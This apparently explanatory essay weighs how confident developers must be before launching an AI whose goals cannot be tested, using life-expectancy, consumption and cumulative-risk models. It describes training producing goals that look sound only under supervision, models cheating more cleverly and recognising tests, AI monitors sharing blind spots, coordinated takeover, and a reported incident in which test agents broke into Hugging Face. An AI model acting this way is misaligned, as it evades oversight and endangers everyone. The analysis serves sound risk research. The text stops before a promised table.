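# How Confident to Be Before Launching a Powerful AI Whose Goals Cannot Be Fully Tested

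## The launch decision and the failure in question

The launch decision is a developer's choice of whether to launch an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a fault in the system's goals could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. The developer cannot fully test those goals before the system has the power to do this. Tests, arguments and expert judgement can raise the developer's confidence that the system is safe, but not to 100 percent. The developer therefore has to decide whether 95, 98, 99 or some other percentage is enough.

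A *goal system* is whatever in an AI system determines the outcomes it works towards, whether programmers wrote it or training produced it. A *launch* gives the system enough power or freedom of action that nobody could correct a fault in its goal system afterwards. *Catastrophic failure* means that the launched system causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A person's *risk ceiling* is the highest probability of catastrophic failure at which they judge a launch acceptable.

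A launch in this sense can happen inside a company, well before any public release. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that staff cannot test a model without first deploying it to testers, and that a model with dangerous powers of persuasion could use those powers on them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a spokesperson for the AI company Anthropic as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

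### Why goals can look sound until the system is powerful

Early writers on the subject expected to design an AI's goals directly. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the features that a benevolent "goal architecture" would need. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the current process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A company trains a model to predict a very large body of data, then uses methods such as reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to draw out the abilities it wants. Nobody writes the goals down at any stage. Any goals the model ends up with are encoded in billions of numerical parameters, and developers infer them mainly from its behaviour.

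A system's behaviour is an ambiguous guide to its goals. Suppose a company trains a system to write accurate reports and rewards it whenever human checkers approve. Training could produce a system that aims at accuracy, or one that aims at approval. As long as the checkers catch every error, both systems write the same reports, and the company cannot tell from them which system it has. The difference appears only when the system can deceive the checkers or seize the process that grants approval. Paul Christiano argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training does push models towards pursuing high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano co-invented a standard method for training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

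More power also gives a system more options. A weak system with the goal of controlling the world has no realistic way to achieve it, so its best course is to cooperate, and its developer sees only cooperation. The research agenda *Generalization and caution agenda* gives the example of a system whose only goal is paperclips, which behaves well under human supervision but not outside it. Researchers call such a change between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the core problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Good behaviour has to carry over from settings where a bad choice does little harm to settings where one bad choice would be catastrophic.

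New abilities make the shift harder to prepare for. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could not predict which abilities would appear at which level of predictive accuracy. When the company upgraded to a sufficiently accurate model, that model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. He expects other abilities as important as this one to appear, but does not know what they will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

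The definition of a goal system does not require volition or consciousness, so it can still apply if sceptics are right to doubt that AI systems have goals in any serious sense. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) finds little evidence that the agents in recent incidents acted of their own volition, and attributes their conduct to tactics they had learned. It also accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. If a system has learned to get around whatever stands between it and a high score, and then receives great power, the harm is the same whether it acts of its own volition or uses learned tactics.

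### Why a launch can be irreversible

An early statement of the problem comes from a May 2011 phone call and follow-up emails between Holden Karnofsky, who was assessing charities at GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They were discussing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the safety of future AI. Tallinn, who was sympathetic to its work, said that every form of "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise of a superhumanly capable machine, is dangerous because all are "one-way transitions that we can't course-correct nor reverse". Karnofsky asked why an earlier wording about time to react had disappeared from the transcript. Tallinn replied that he had only tried to be more precise, because in a hard takeoff, by definition, people would have no time to react.

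A failed launch could be irreversible because the AI moves too fast to be corrected or because it resists correction. A commenter in the discussion *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) calls a try critical if it will probably rule out any later one. For example, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could stop its makers from building a second. Another commenter there prefers to describe the problem in terms of control engineering. A controller loses control of a system once the system drifts off course faster than the controller can correct it, and an AI could both speed up the drift and interfere with the correction.

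Tallinn had sudden takeoffs in mind, but a slower process can also pass a point of no return. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places that point where AI systems first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, people's safety depends on the systems choosing not to do this, rather than on their being unable to. The advantage may belong to one system, to several that can coordinate, or to several that never coordinate but all seek power within the same period. Carlsmith thinks the world can and should prevent the one-system case by keeping everyone else strong enough relative to any single AI. The case of several coordinating systems is harder to prevent, because the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs.

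A developer therefore cannot tell from the system alone whether it is about to launch. The same model might be correctable in a world with strong defences but uncorrectable in one where AI systems already run the power grid and the army. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when the first critical try is under way.

Karnofsky objected to the whole picture, arguing in his exchange with Tallinn that a very capable AI could simply report what it predicts, as Google Maps proposes a route without driving the car, and that people would not connect it to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn answered that the connection takes one trivial extra program, and that rival groups would be under enormous pressure to make it. He gave Karnofsky's harmless scenario a probability of less than 10 percent because so many conditions had to hold together, and probably less than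 1 percent once he counted the other evidence. Later developments support Tallinn on this point, since by 2025 Häggström could describe a strong trend towards AI agents with access to the internet and other tools. Karnofsky himself did not find it realistic that anyone could be confident enough in a system that rewrites itself, no matter how thoroughly experts had checked the design. A year later, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reprints, he put the probability of a bad outcome above 90 percent even after 100 leading experts had checked the argument for safety.

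Developers can still learn before an irreversible launch. Carlsmith notes that engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt because they had practised in conditions close enough to the real ones, and that developers can learn from any AI failure that humanity survives. At least one instructive failure has already happened, in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face and, in the account that accompanies Christiano's lectures, followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. People stopped them, so the episode falls outside the definition of a launch. Participants in the discussion of irretrievability mostly agree that developers can learn something from trials with weaker systems. They dispute whether the lessons carry over well enough to a system that can defeat its overseers, and none of them offers a measurement that would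 settle this.

The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new models altogether. Anonymous sources cannot show how widespread these doubts are, but people have said similar things under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. By then, Anthropic had delayed work on one recent model to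 allow for more security.

### Confidence, failure rates and bounds

People discussing such a system may make three statements that sound alike but mean different things: "I am 99 percent confident it is safe", "its failure probability is 1 percent", and "we are 99 percent confident that its failure probability is below some figure".

"I am 99 percent confident it is safe" describes one person's belief, based on the evidence they have. The other 1 percent is the chance they give to the system being unsafe for any reason, including faults that nobody has thought of. Two careful experts can be 99 percent and 80 percent confident that the same system is safe, because they have seen different evidence or weigh it differently.

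Someone who says that a system's failure probability is 1 percent is making a claim about the system itself, that about one in 100 similar launches would end in catastrophe. Supporting this claim requires a record of comparable launches or a well-tested model of how such failures arise. Häggström writes that no reliable estimates of this kind exist for new AI models. Christiano says that there is no reference class to consult, and that any number for an AI takeover expresses somebody's subjective opinion.

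A decision-maker's confidence can differ from the actual probability of failure, as a case from 1945 shows. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project could not fully rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that ignition was physically impossible, so the probability of failure was zero all along. A physicist who was 99 percent confident in July 1945 that the test was safe was still reasoning properly from the available evidence, and the decision had to rest on that evidence. A developer may also err in the opposite direction and be 99 percent confident in a system whose goals will certainly lead to disaster.

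"We are 99 percent confident that its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000" contains two numbers, and it is easy to quote only the reassuring one. The overall probability of failure has to include the 1 percent in which the bound is wrong:

overall probability = 0.99 × (probability if the bound holds) + 0.01 × (probability if it does not)

The first term covers the case where the bound holds and contributes at most about 0.01 percent. The second covers the case where the bound is wrong. It contributes 0.5 percent if the system would then have an even chance of failing. If the system would certainly fail, the total risk is about 1 percent, a hundred times the bound. In both scenarios, a developer who reports only "below 1 in 10,000" leaves out most of the risk.

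### A developer who is 98 percent confident

Take a developer that wants to give a new system broad authority: to direct other AI systems, spend money, write and install software, and act without a person approving each step. The developer is 98 percent confident that the system is safe. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If the remaining 2 percent stands entirely for human extinction, the expected number of deaths is

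0.02 × 8.2 billion = 164 million.

At 95 percent confidence the expected death toll is 410 million, and at 99 percent it is 82 million. The figure of 164 million is an average over many such gambles; this launch would either work and kill no one or fail and kill everyone. Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million risk and a population of 8 billion, and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that result serious weight but does not treat it as decisive on its own, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. A 2 percent risk, which is close to the chance of drawing one named card from a pack, is not small in that sense.

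The figure of 164 million expected deaths still depends on what the developer meant by "safe". If half of the 2 percent represents takeovers that most people survive, the figure falls to roughly 82 million and leaves out a permanent loss of self-government, which many would count as a catastrophe of nearly the same size. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be powerless. He thinks many people would quite likely die during a takeover or soon after, but his definition does not require that they do.

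The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the outcome. A 2 percent risk over a system's whole life is different from 2 percent a year, which comes to about 6 percent over three years and 18 percent over ten. Published estimates vary in both period and outcome. CBS News reports that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Christiano speaks of "something like a coin flip" for an AI takeover if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, and of a high risk within three years. The two estimates need not conflict, because they concern different events under different conditions.

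The claim should also specify the safeguards. A system might be safe while people monitor its communications and unsafe once they stop, so confidence gained under close monitoring does not carry over to a launch without it. Breakthrough Journal objects to p(doom), an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because such figures look precise while the route to catastrophe and the assumptions behind them go unexamined. That objection is fair when the number is given alone, but it is weaker once the developer writes out the claim that its 98 percent confidence refers to, for example: "If we give this one system the authority described, with the present monitoring and access limits, it will at no later time cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control."

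The sentence concerns one launch, and the risk estimate for a whole series of launches can be very different. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who puts the risk for the decade at more than 10 percent, also called the risk from current models "low". These estimates are consistent because he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, and today's models are an early part of that series.

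### One launch and a series of launches

A ceiling on the risk of each launch does not cap the total risk of a long series of launches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a risk ceiling of 2 percent for AI development as a whole, and Häggström considers what would happen if companies applied it to each new model separately. If that risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every rival's releases too. Häggström concludes that "after a few dozen releases our species will more likely be extinct than alive".

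The arithmetic bears him out. If each launch fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of *n* launches fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a launch causes catastrophe, is 2 percent, humanity survives 35 launches with probability 0.98³⁵, or about 0.49, so the accumulated risk is about 51 percent. Catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 14 launches if *p* is 5 percent, and after 69 launches if *p* is 1 percent.

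The same formula gives the maximum risk per launch when the total risk of a series is capped. To keep the total risk of 100 launches below 1 percent, each may carry a risk of about 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. A developer that is 98 percent confident accepts a 2 percent risk, about 200 times that maximum. If ten companies make ten launches each, the 1 percent cap applies to their combined risk, so each company must make assumptions about the other nine to work out its share.

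The number of such launches is uncertain. Most product releases so far do not count, because people could still correct faults afterward. Carlsmith thinks the first critical try may not be the last even if it succeeds, since someone might then build a still more powerful system with the same kind of advantage.

The calculation also assumes that the launches fail independently, which is doubtful. Developers use the training methods that worry Christiano for more than one model. If those methods produce goals that look sound only under supervision, every system trained with them may have the same flaw. In the extreme case, the 2 percent is the probability that the method fails. Then either all 35 launches are safe or the first ends in catastrophe and no others follow, so the accumulated risk is 2 percent however many launches are planned.

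The first launch carries a 2 percent risk in every row of the table, but the cases in between give different totals.

| What the 2 percent consists of | 1 launch | 10 launches | 35 launches | 100 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate risk in each launch | 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| About half a shared flaw that is fatal at once, half a separate risk in each launch | 2% | 11% | 31% | 64% |
| A 20 percent chance of a shared flaw, which then causes catastrophe in 1 launch out of 10 | 2% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
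| A shared flaw that is fatal at once | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A developer that reports only "98 percent" has not said which row it is in. The real situation is probably somewhere in the middle. Companies use similar methods, which suggests that their systems share flaws. But each generation of models also has abilities that nobody predicted, and these add a risk that earlier launches did not carry. For the same reason, a run of successful launches is weaker evidence than it looks. A flaw in the common method might stay harmless in ten systems and cause harm in the eleventh, because that system is the first able to act on it.

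Shared flaws lower the total risk over a series of launches, but they can raise the risk of a single launch. Suppose the developer has three other AI systems watch the new one, and each would miss a takeover attempt 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it once in 1,000 attempts, but if they share the same training and blind spot, all three miss it once in 10. Systems that never communicate can also fail at the same time. Carlsmith describes how a war or natural disaster could give many AI systems a reason to seize power in the same period, and one visible attempt could prompt others to join in. A developer whose 98 percent confidence rests on several AI monitors should therefore check how alike they are before multiplying their failure rates.

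## How much risk the benefits could outweigh

How much risk a developer should accept depends on what a successful launch would bring and what would happen without it. The simplest version of the decision is a choice between launching now and never launching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* from a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future generations, which can greatly reduce the maximum acceptable risk.

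### Launching now or never

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 more years to live, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A constant yearly risk of death *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so the average person would have about 1,400 more years.

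If the launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, so that people live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death without the system and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

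*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

A life twice as good raises the 33 percent limit to 67 percent, but the 97 percent limit only to 98.6 percent.

If the developer is 98 percent confident, launching gives the average person 0.98 × 1,400 = 1,372 expected years of life instead of 40. This figure already accounts for the 164 million expected deaths. They amount to an average loss of 0.8 years per living person (2 percent of 40), compared with an expected gain of about 1,333 years.

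If success would give people *k* times the life they would otherwise have, the highest acceptable risk of failure is 1 − 1/*k*. For a 2 percent risk to be acceptable, *k* must be about 1.02, which adds ten months to a remaining life of 40 years, so the developer needs far less than 1,400 years. At 95 percent confidence, success must add about two years, and at 99 percent, five months. Anyone who accepts this way of counting and expects even modest medical progress from the system will therefore approve the launch at 98 percent confidence. People who reject the launch must object to the way of counting or to the choice of "never" as the alternative.

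### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of death during surgery, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient may sensibly accept a risk that would be absurd for a healthy person. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is wrong because a person who declines to play is safe, while people who decline superintelligence go on dying, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

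Launching a powerful AI differs from surgery in that a patient decides for himself, whereas a developer would decide for 8.2 billion people. This is the core of Häggström's objection about consent. Another difference is that a patient who dies in surgery leaves a family and a society behind, whereas the AI could kill everyone.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows why the second difference matters. It models people who face a yearly risk *m* of their own death and a yearly risk *M* of human extinction. The two risks are interchangeable to someone who cares only about their own life, because either one would end it. But if someone values their family line, children make up for the deaths of their parents, so only *M* affects the calculation as long as the line keeps a constant size.

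Suppose *m* is 2.5 percent and *M* is 0.1 percent. The first person can expect about 38 more years, while the family line can expect 1,000. A single 2 percent risk of extinction reduces the first person's expected future by 0.8 years and the family line's by 20. The line also gains less from success. If its size stays constant, the same number of its members are alive each year whether they live to 80 or to 1,400, so longer lives add no years to its total. The surgery comparison therefore fits people's interest in their own survival much better than their interest in their families' survival.

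The result also depends on how dangerous the world already is. If *M* were 1 percent a year, the family line could expect only 100 years, and the 2 percent risk would reduce that by two years. Growiec and Prettner conclude from this effect that people who recognise a high risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

### What the 97 percent assumes

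The simple model treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although accepting gives the same expected number of years as declining. He uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics research, as a typical measure of how the value of extra years declines. Applied to whole lifetimes, that curvature makes the 1,400 years worth about 14 times the 40 years, and the ceiling on acceptable risk falls only slightly, to 93 percent.

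Discounting the future has a larger effect. If a person gives each year 3 percent less weight than the year before, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, because most of the extra years are far away. The ceiling then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

The acceptable risk could fall to zero on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. A launch would then offer almost nothing to people who would have reached 70 anyway, unless it also made their lives better. Bostrom rejects the view because old age now usually comes with illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study weakens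 the claim that old people place little value on living longer, but it cannot show how much anyone would value a thousand extra years.

The ceiling also varies from person to person. If success adds 20 years to everyone's life, the ceiling is 71 percent for someone with 8 years left and 25 percent for someone with 60. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would allow more risk.

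The average length of life can rise even if very few people benefit. Suppose one person in 1,000 receives the long life and everyone else keeps their 40 years. With a 2 percent risk, the average still rises from 40 years to about 40.5, so launching still satisfies the rule, although 999 people in 1,000 bear the risk and get nothing for it. The same arithmetic applies if everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a long life. Because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40, even that small chance outweighs a 2 percent risk of death under the rule.

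The most fragile assumption is that without a launch now, people would never get the benefits. They might still gain the same 1,400 years from ordinary medical research or from a safer system built later. If the chance of that is 50 percent, they can expect 720 years without the launch, and the ceiling on acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 49 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the ceiling is about 10 percent, and at 98 percent it is 1.9 percent, just too low for the developer to launch. The 97 percent figure therefore hardly applies to a developer who could wait, and Bostrom's own models of delay often favour a short pause once the system exists.

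### The objection from footnote 21

In footnote 21, Bostrom says that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Critics object that if the two are equivalent, the rule that allows a 97 percent chance of killing everyone also allows killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Both options give an average of 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400), compared with the 40 people would otherwise have, but almost everyone would find the second option monstrous.

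The objection is stronger for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. About 246 million people would survive the certain killing and could rebuild and have descendants, but nobody could after a failed gamble. A person who rejects the killing therefore seems to have even more reason to reject the gamble.

It also applies to the developer with a 2 percent risk. The same arithmetic would justify killing 164 million people, chosen at random, to give everyone else very long lives. Few people would permit this, even though average life expectancy would rise to 1,372 years.

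A defender of the model can reply that the two cases differ in ways an average does not capture. Choosing people and killing them is a different act from developing a technology that might fail. The killing also has a very unequal outcome, because some people lose everything for the sake of others, while everyone in the gamble shares the same fate. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but a defender who relies on them has to accept that expected life-years do not settle what a developer may do. Some of the same considerations, such as whether the people affected agreed to the risk, also count against the gamble.

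Bostrom's rule shows only that, on his stated assumptions, launching at a risk below 97 percent raises the life expectancy of people alive today. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves the impersonal view for later work and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status.

Bostrom's probability also covers only deaths, not takeovers that people survive. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97 percent, perhaps as high as 100. This holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living, which he assumes in his formula. If failure were as bad as the 1,400 years are good, the highest tolerable probability of failure would be 49 percent.

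### When the benefit is wealth

Bostrom's ceilings are high because he counts the benefit in years of life. Economists usually count it in consumption, the goods and services that people use, and an extra dollar of consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. Above 1, well-being approaches a maximum as consumption grows.

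The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year of use and carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. A planner who wants the best expected outcome for everyone keeps running it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < yearly growth ÷ yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is around $40,000, so the left side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10, and the planner starts. As people grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, and the left side rises until it reaches 10. At that point the planner switches the AI off. How soon this happens depends on the coefficient:

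| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5 and the planner never starts, whatever the coefficient is. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

Jones's planner can stop at any time, so the totals in the table are not the highest acceptable risks for a single launch, but those can be calculated from the same measures of well-being. At a coefficient of 2, well-being today is 6 on his scale and the maximum is 7. Unlimited wealth would make life only 7/6 as good as it is now, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent. At a coefficient of 3, the maximum is 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is 8 percent. At a coefficient of 1, well-being has no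 maximum, and a 55-fold rise in consumption would justify a risk of 40 percent.

A single risk of 2 percent is below all of these. It is worth taking if success permanently raises consumption by about 13 percent at a coefficient of 1, or about 15 percent at a coefficient of 3. The coefficient greatly affects whether a 20 percent risk is acceptable but barely affects whether a 2 percent risk is.

Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, planners can accept large extinction risks even at high coefficients of risk aversion, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Without discounting, living twice as long makes a life twice as good and would justify a 50 percent risk of extinction, whereas unlimited wealth at a coefficient of 2 makes each year only slightly better. This is most of the reason Bostrom accepts more risk than Jones's cautious planners.

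Jones also expects people to disagree depending on their income. At a coefficient of 2, someone living on half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. That person would start the AI at a yearly risk of 2 percent, which the average American would refuse.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower limits on acceptable risk. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year under human control with one that grows by 30 percent a year after AI systems take over the main decisions. With a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent at a coefficient of 1, but only 0.28 percent at 1.5, which they regard as realistic, and about 0.001 percent at 2. The developer's 2 percent risk is about seven times the 0.28 percent limit.

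These results depend heavily on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner express consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which their measure of well-being is zero. Their published ceilings match present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. At a coefficient of 1.5, this puts well-being today at 99.5 percent of the maximum, so growth could add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

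If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption and everything else stays the same, their equations give ceilings of 59, 16 and 8 percent at coefficients of 1, 1.5 and 2. Confidence of 98 percent is enough in all three cases. Jones's figure has better support because it comes from estimates of how people trade money against their own risk of death. But those estimates concern individual deaths, and people may reasonably place a higher value on preventing everyone's death at once. Growiec and Prettner call applying standard risk preferences to extinction "uncharted territory".

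Even a planner with a high ceiling on acceptable risk has strong reasons to reduce the risk first. At a coefficient of 1, where launching with a 45 percent risk is still better than never launching, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. By the same calculation, the planner would give up 34 percent every year to remove the developer's 2 percent risk. A launch can therefore be better than never launching and still be a serious mistake, if the developer could have made it safer for less than the planner would give up.

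### Counting future generations

Discounting at 3 percent gives almost no weight to the distant future. At a coefficient of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. People who hold the impersonal view usually reject such discounting, since they see no reason to count a life for less just because it comes later.

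The simple life-expectancy model can be extended to include future people. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another *F* years at its present size, and that a successful launch gives everyone now alive their 1,400 years but does not change the rest of the future. Failure then destroys *F* years of future life for every person alive today, in addition to their own remaining years. Launching is better than never launching if

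(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, or *x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

If the future lasts 100,000 years, the highest acceptable risk is 1.3 percent, so 99 percent confidence would be enough for a developer to launch but 98 percent would not. If it lasts a million years, the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.14 percent. The 2 percent risk that remains at 98 percent confidence becomes unacceptable once the length of the future, *F*, is greater than about 67,000 years.

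It is uncertain whether humanity will last that long. Growiec and Prettner, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord, suggest that if natural disasters were the only danger, humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years, and perhaps millions. They think nuclear and biological weapons reduce this by a factor of 10 to 100. That leaves between a few thousand and several hundred thousand years, a range that includes 67,000.

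The ceiling depends just as much on the weight given to future people. Someone who expects a future of 100,000 years but gives future lives a hundredth of the weight of present ones gets a ceiling of 57 percent. Defenders of a strictly person-affecting view would set the weight at zero, since they do not think that creating additional happy people is good in itself. Many people care about what happens to humanity after their deaths but do not care about every possible person equally, so their ceilings could lie anywhere between the ceilings for zero weight and equal weight.

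The impersonal view can allow a higher ceiling on risk, because a successful launch might protect humanity from other dangers. If that protection made a 100,000-year future a tenth longer, the ceiling would rise from 1.3 percent to 10 percent. Someone who cares about the distant future may therefore have as much to gain as to lose from a launch when the only alternative is never launching.

On the impersonal view, almost any risk that the developer could avoid by taking more time outweighs the benefit of launching sooner. Waiting a few years delays the long future only slightly, while even a 1 percent risk threatens all of it. If humanity has 100,000 years ahead of it, lowering the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth 1,000 years of delay, provided that the delay brings no dangers of its own. Bostrom made this kind of argument long before his paper on timing, in *Astronomical Waste*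 (2003). By his own summary, that paper shows that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk.

### The ceilings side by side

Aaronson sets a ceiling of 2 percent on the risk he would accept from AI development as a whole, which he calls his "Faust parameter". In *On being wrong about AI*, he explains with some irony that he took the geometric mean of about 50 percent, which his friends who worry about AI might consider sane, and about 0.1 percent, which his other friends might, then rounded the result down from 2.2 percent. He did not use a model. His estimate of the actual risk is also 2 percent, so the two numbers are easy to confuse. Someone who held both would find AI development exactly at the limit of acceptable risk, with no room for error in the estimate. The developer who is 98 percent confident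 would use up the whole ceiling in a single launch.

The table compares the developer's 2 percent risk with the highest risk the benefits could outweigh under each set of assumptions. The alternative is never to launch, except in the rows that mention another way to get the benefits.

| View and assumptions | Risk ceiling | Is 98 percent confidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, success brings 1,400 years of life | 97% | Yes |
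| The same, with future years discounted at 3 percent | 44% | Yes |
| Bostrom, success brings 60 years of life | 33% | Yes |
| 1,400 years, but people have a 98 percent chance of them without this launch | 1.9% | No, narrowly |
| "Full cup", for people who would reach 70 anyway and whose lives get no better | About 0 | No |
| Jones's measure of well-being, coefficient of 2, unlimited wealth | 14% | Yes |
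| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 1 | 45% | Yes |
| Growiec and Prettner, coefficient of 1.5 | 0.28% | No |
| The same, with a year of life worth six years of consumption | 16% | Yes |
| Impersonal view, future of 100,000 years that success does not lengthen | 1.3% | No, but 99 percent is |
| Impersonal view, same benefits available later at a lower risk | Close to 0 | No |
| Aaronson's "Faust parameter", for all AI development | 2% | Only if no other launch adds any risk |

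## Launching now compared with waiting

A developer can launch now, launch later, or never launch. Suppose the system has a 2 percent risk of catastrophic failure, one more year of safety work would cut that to 1.8 percent, and humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from other causes during that year. Launching now gives a 98 percent chance of a good outcome. Launching in a year gives 0.999 × 0.982, or 98.1 percent. If the background risk stays at 0.1 percent a year, never launching is the worst option in the long run, because some other disaster will eventually destroy humanity.

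The developer can repeat this comparison every year. At some point the launch risk is so low that waiting another year would do more harm than good. That level of risk is the risk ceiling for a developer who can wait.

### The rule for when to stop waiting

Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) that finds this point by comparing the background risk that builds up during a delay with the one-off risk of launching. In the model, humanity either comes through safely or goes extinct. Background risk is *b* per year. The launch risk is *p*, and safety work reduces it at a proportional rate of *g* per year.

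Humanity survives *t* years of waiting with probability e⁻ᵇᵗ, and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of a good outcome is therefore

*W* = e⁻ᵇᵗ × (1 − *p*).

Waiting a little longer changes *W* in two ways. Safety work lowers the launch risk, which adds *g* × *p* per year. A background disaster may strike before the launch, which takes away *b* × (1 − *p*) per year. The factor 1 − *p* appears because a background disaster changes nothing if the launch was going to fail anyway. Together these give

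d*W*/d*t* = e⁻ᵇᵗ × [*g* × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*)].

Waiting improves the odds as long as *g* × *p* is larger than *b* × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = *b* / (*g* + *b*).

Because *p* keeps falling, the chance of a good outcome peaks here, and any further delay reduces it. A developer should wait if its risk is above *b*/(*g* + *b*) and launch if it is below.

The same formula works for someone who counts only people now alive. In that case, *b* is the share of them who die each year, assuming a successful launch would prevent nearly all of those deaths. The 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. The table shows the ceilings and how long developers at three levels of confidence should wait.

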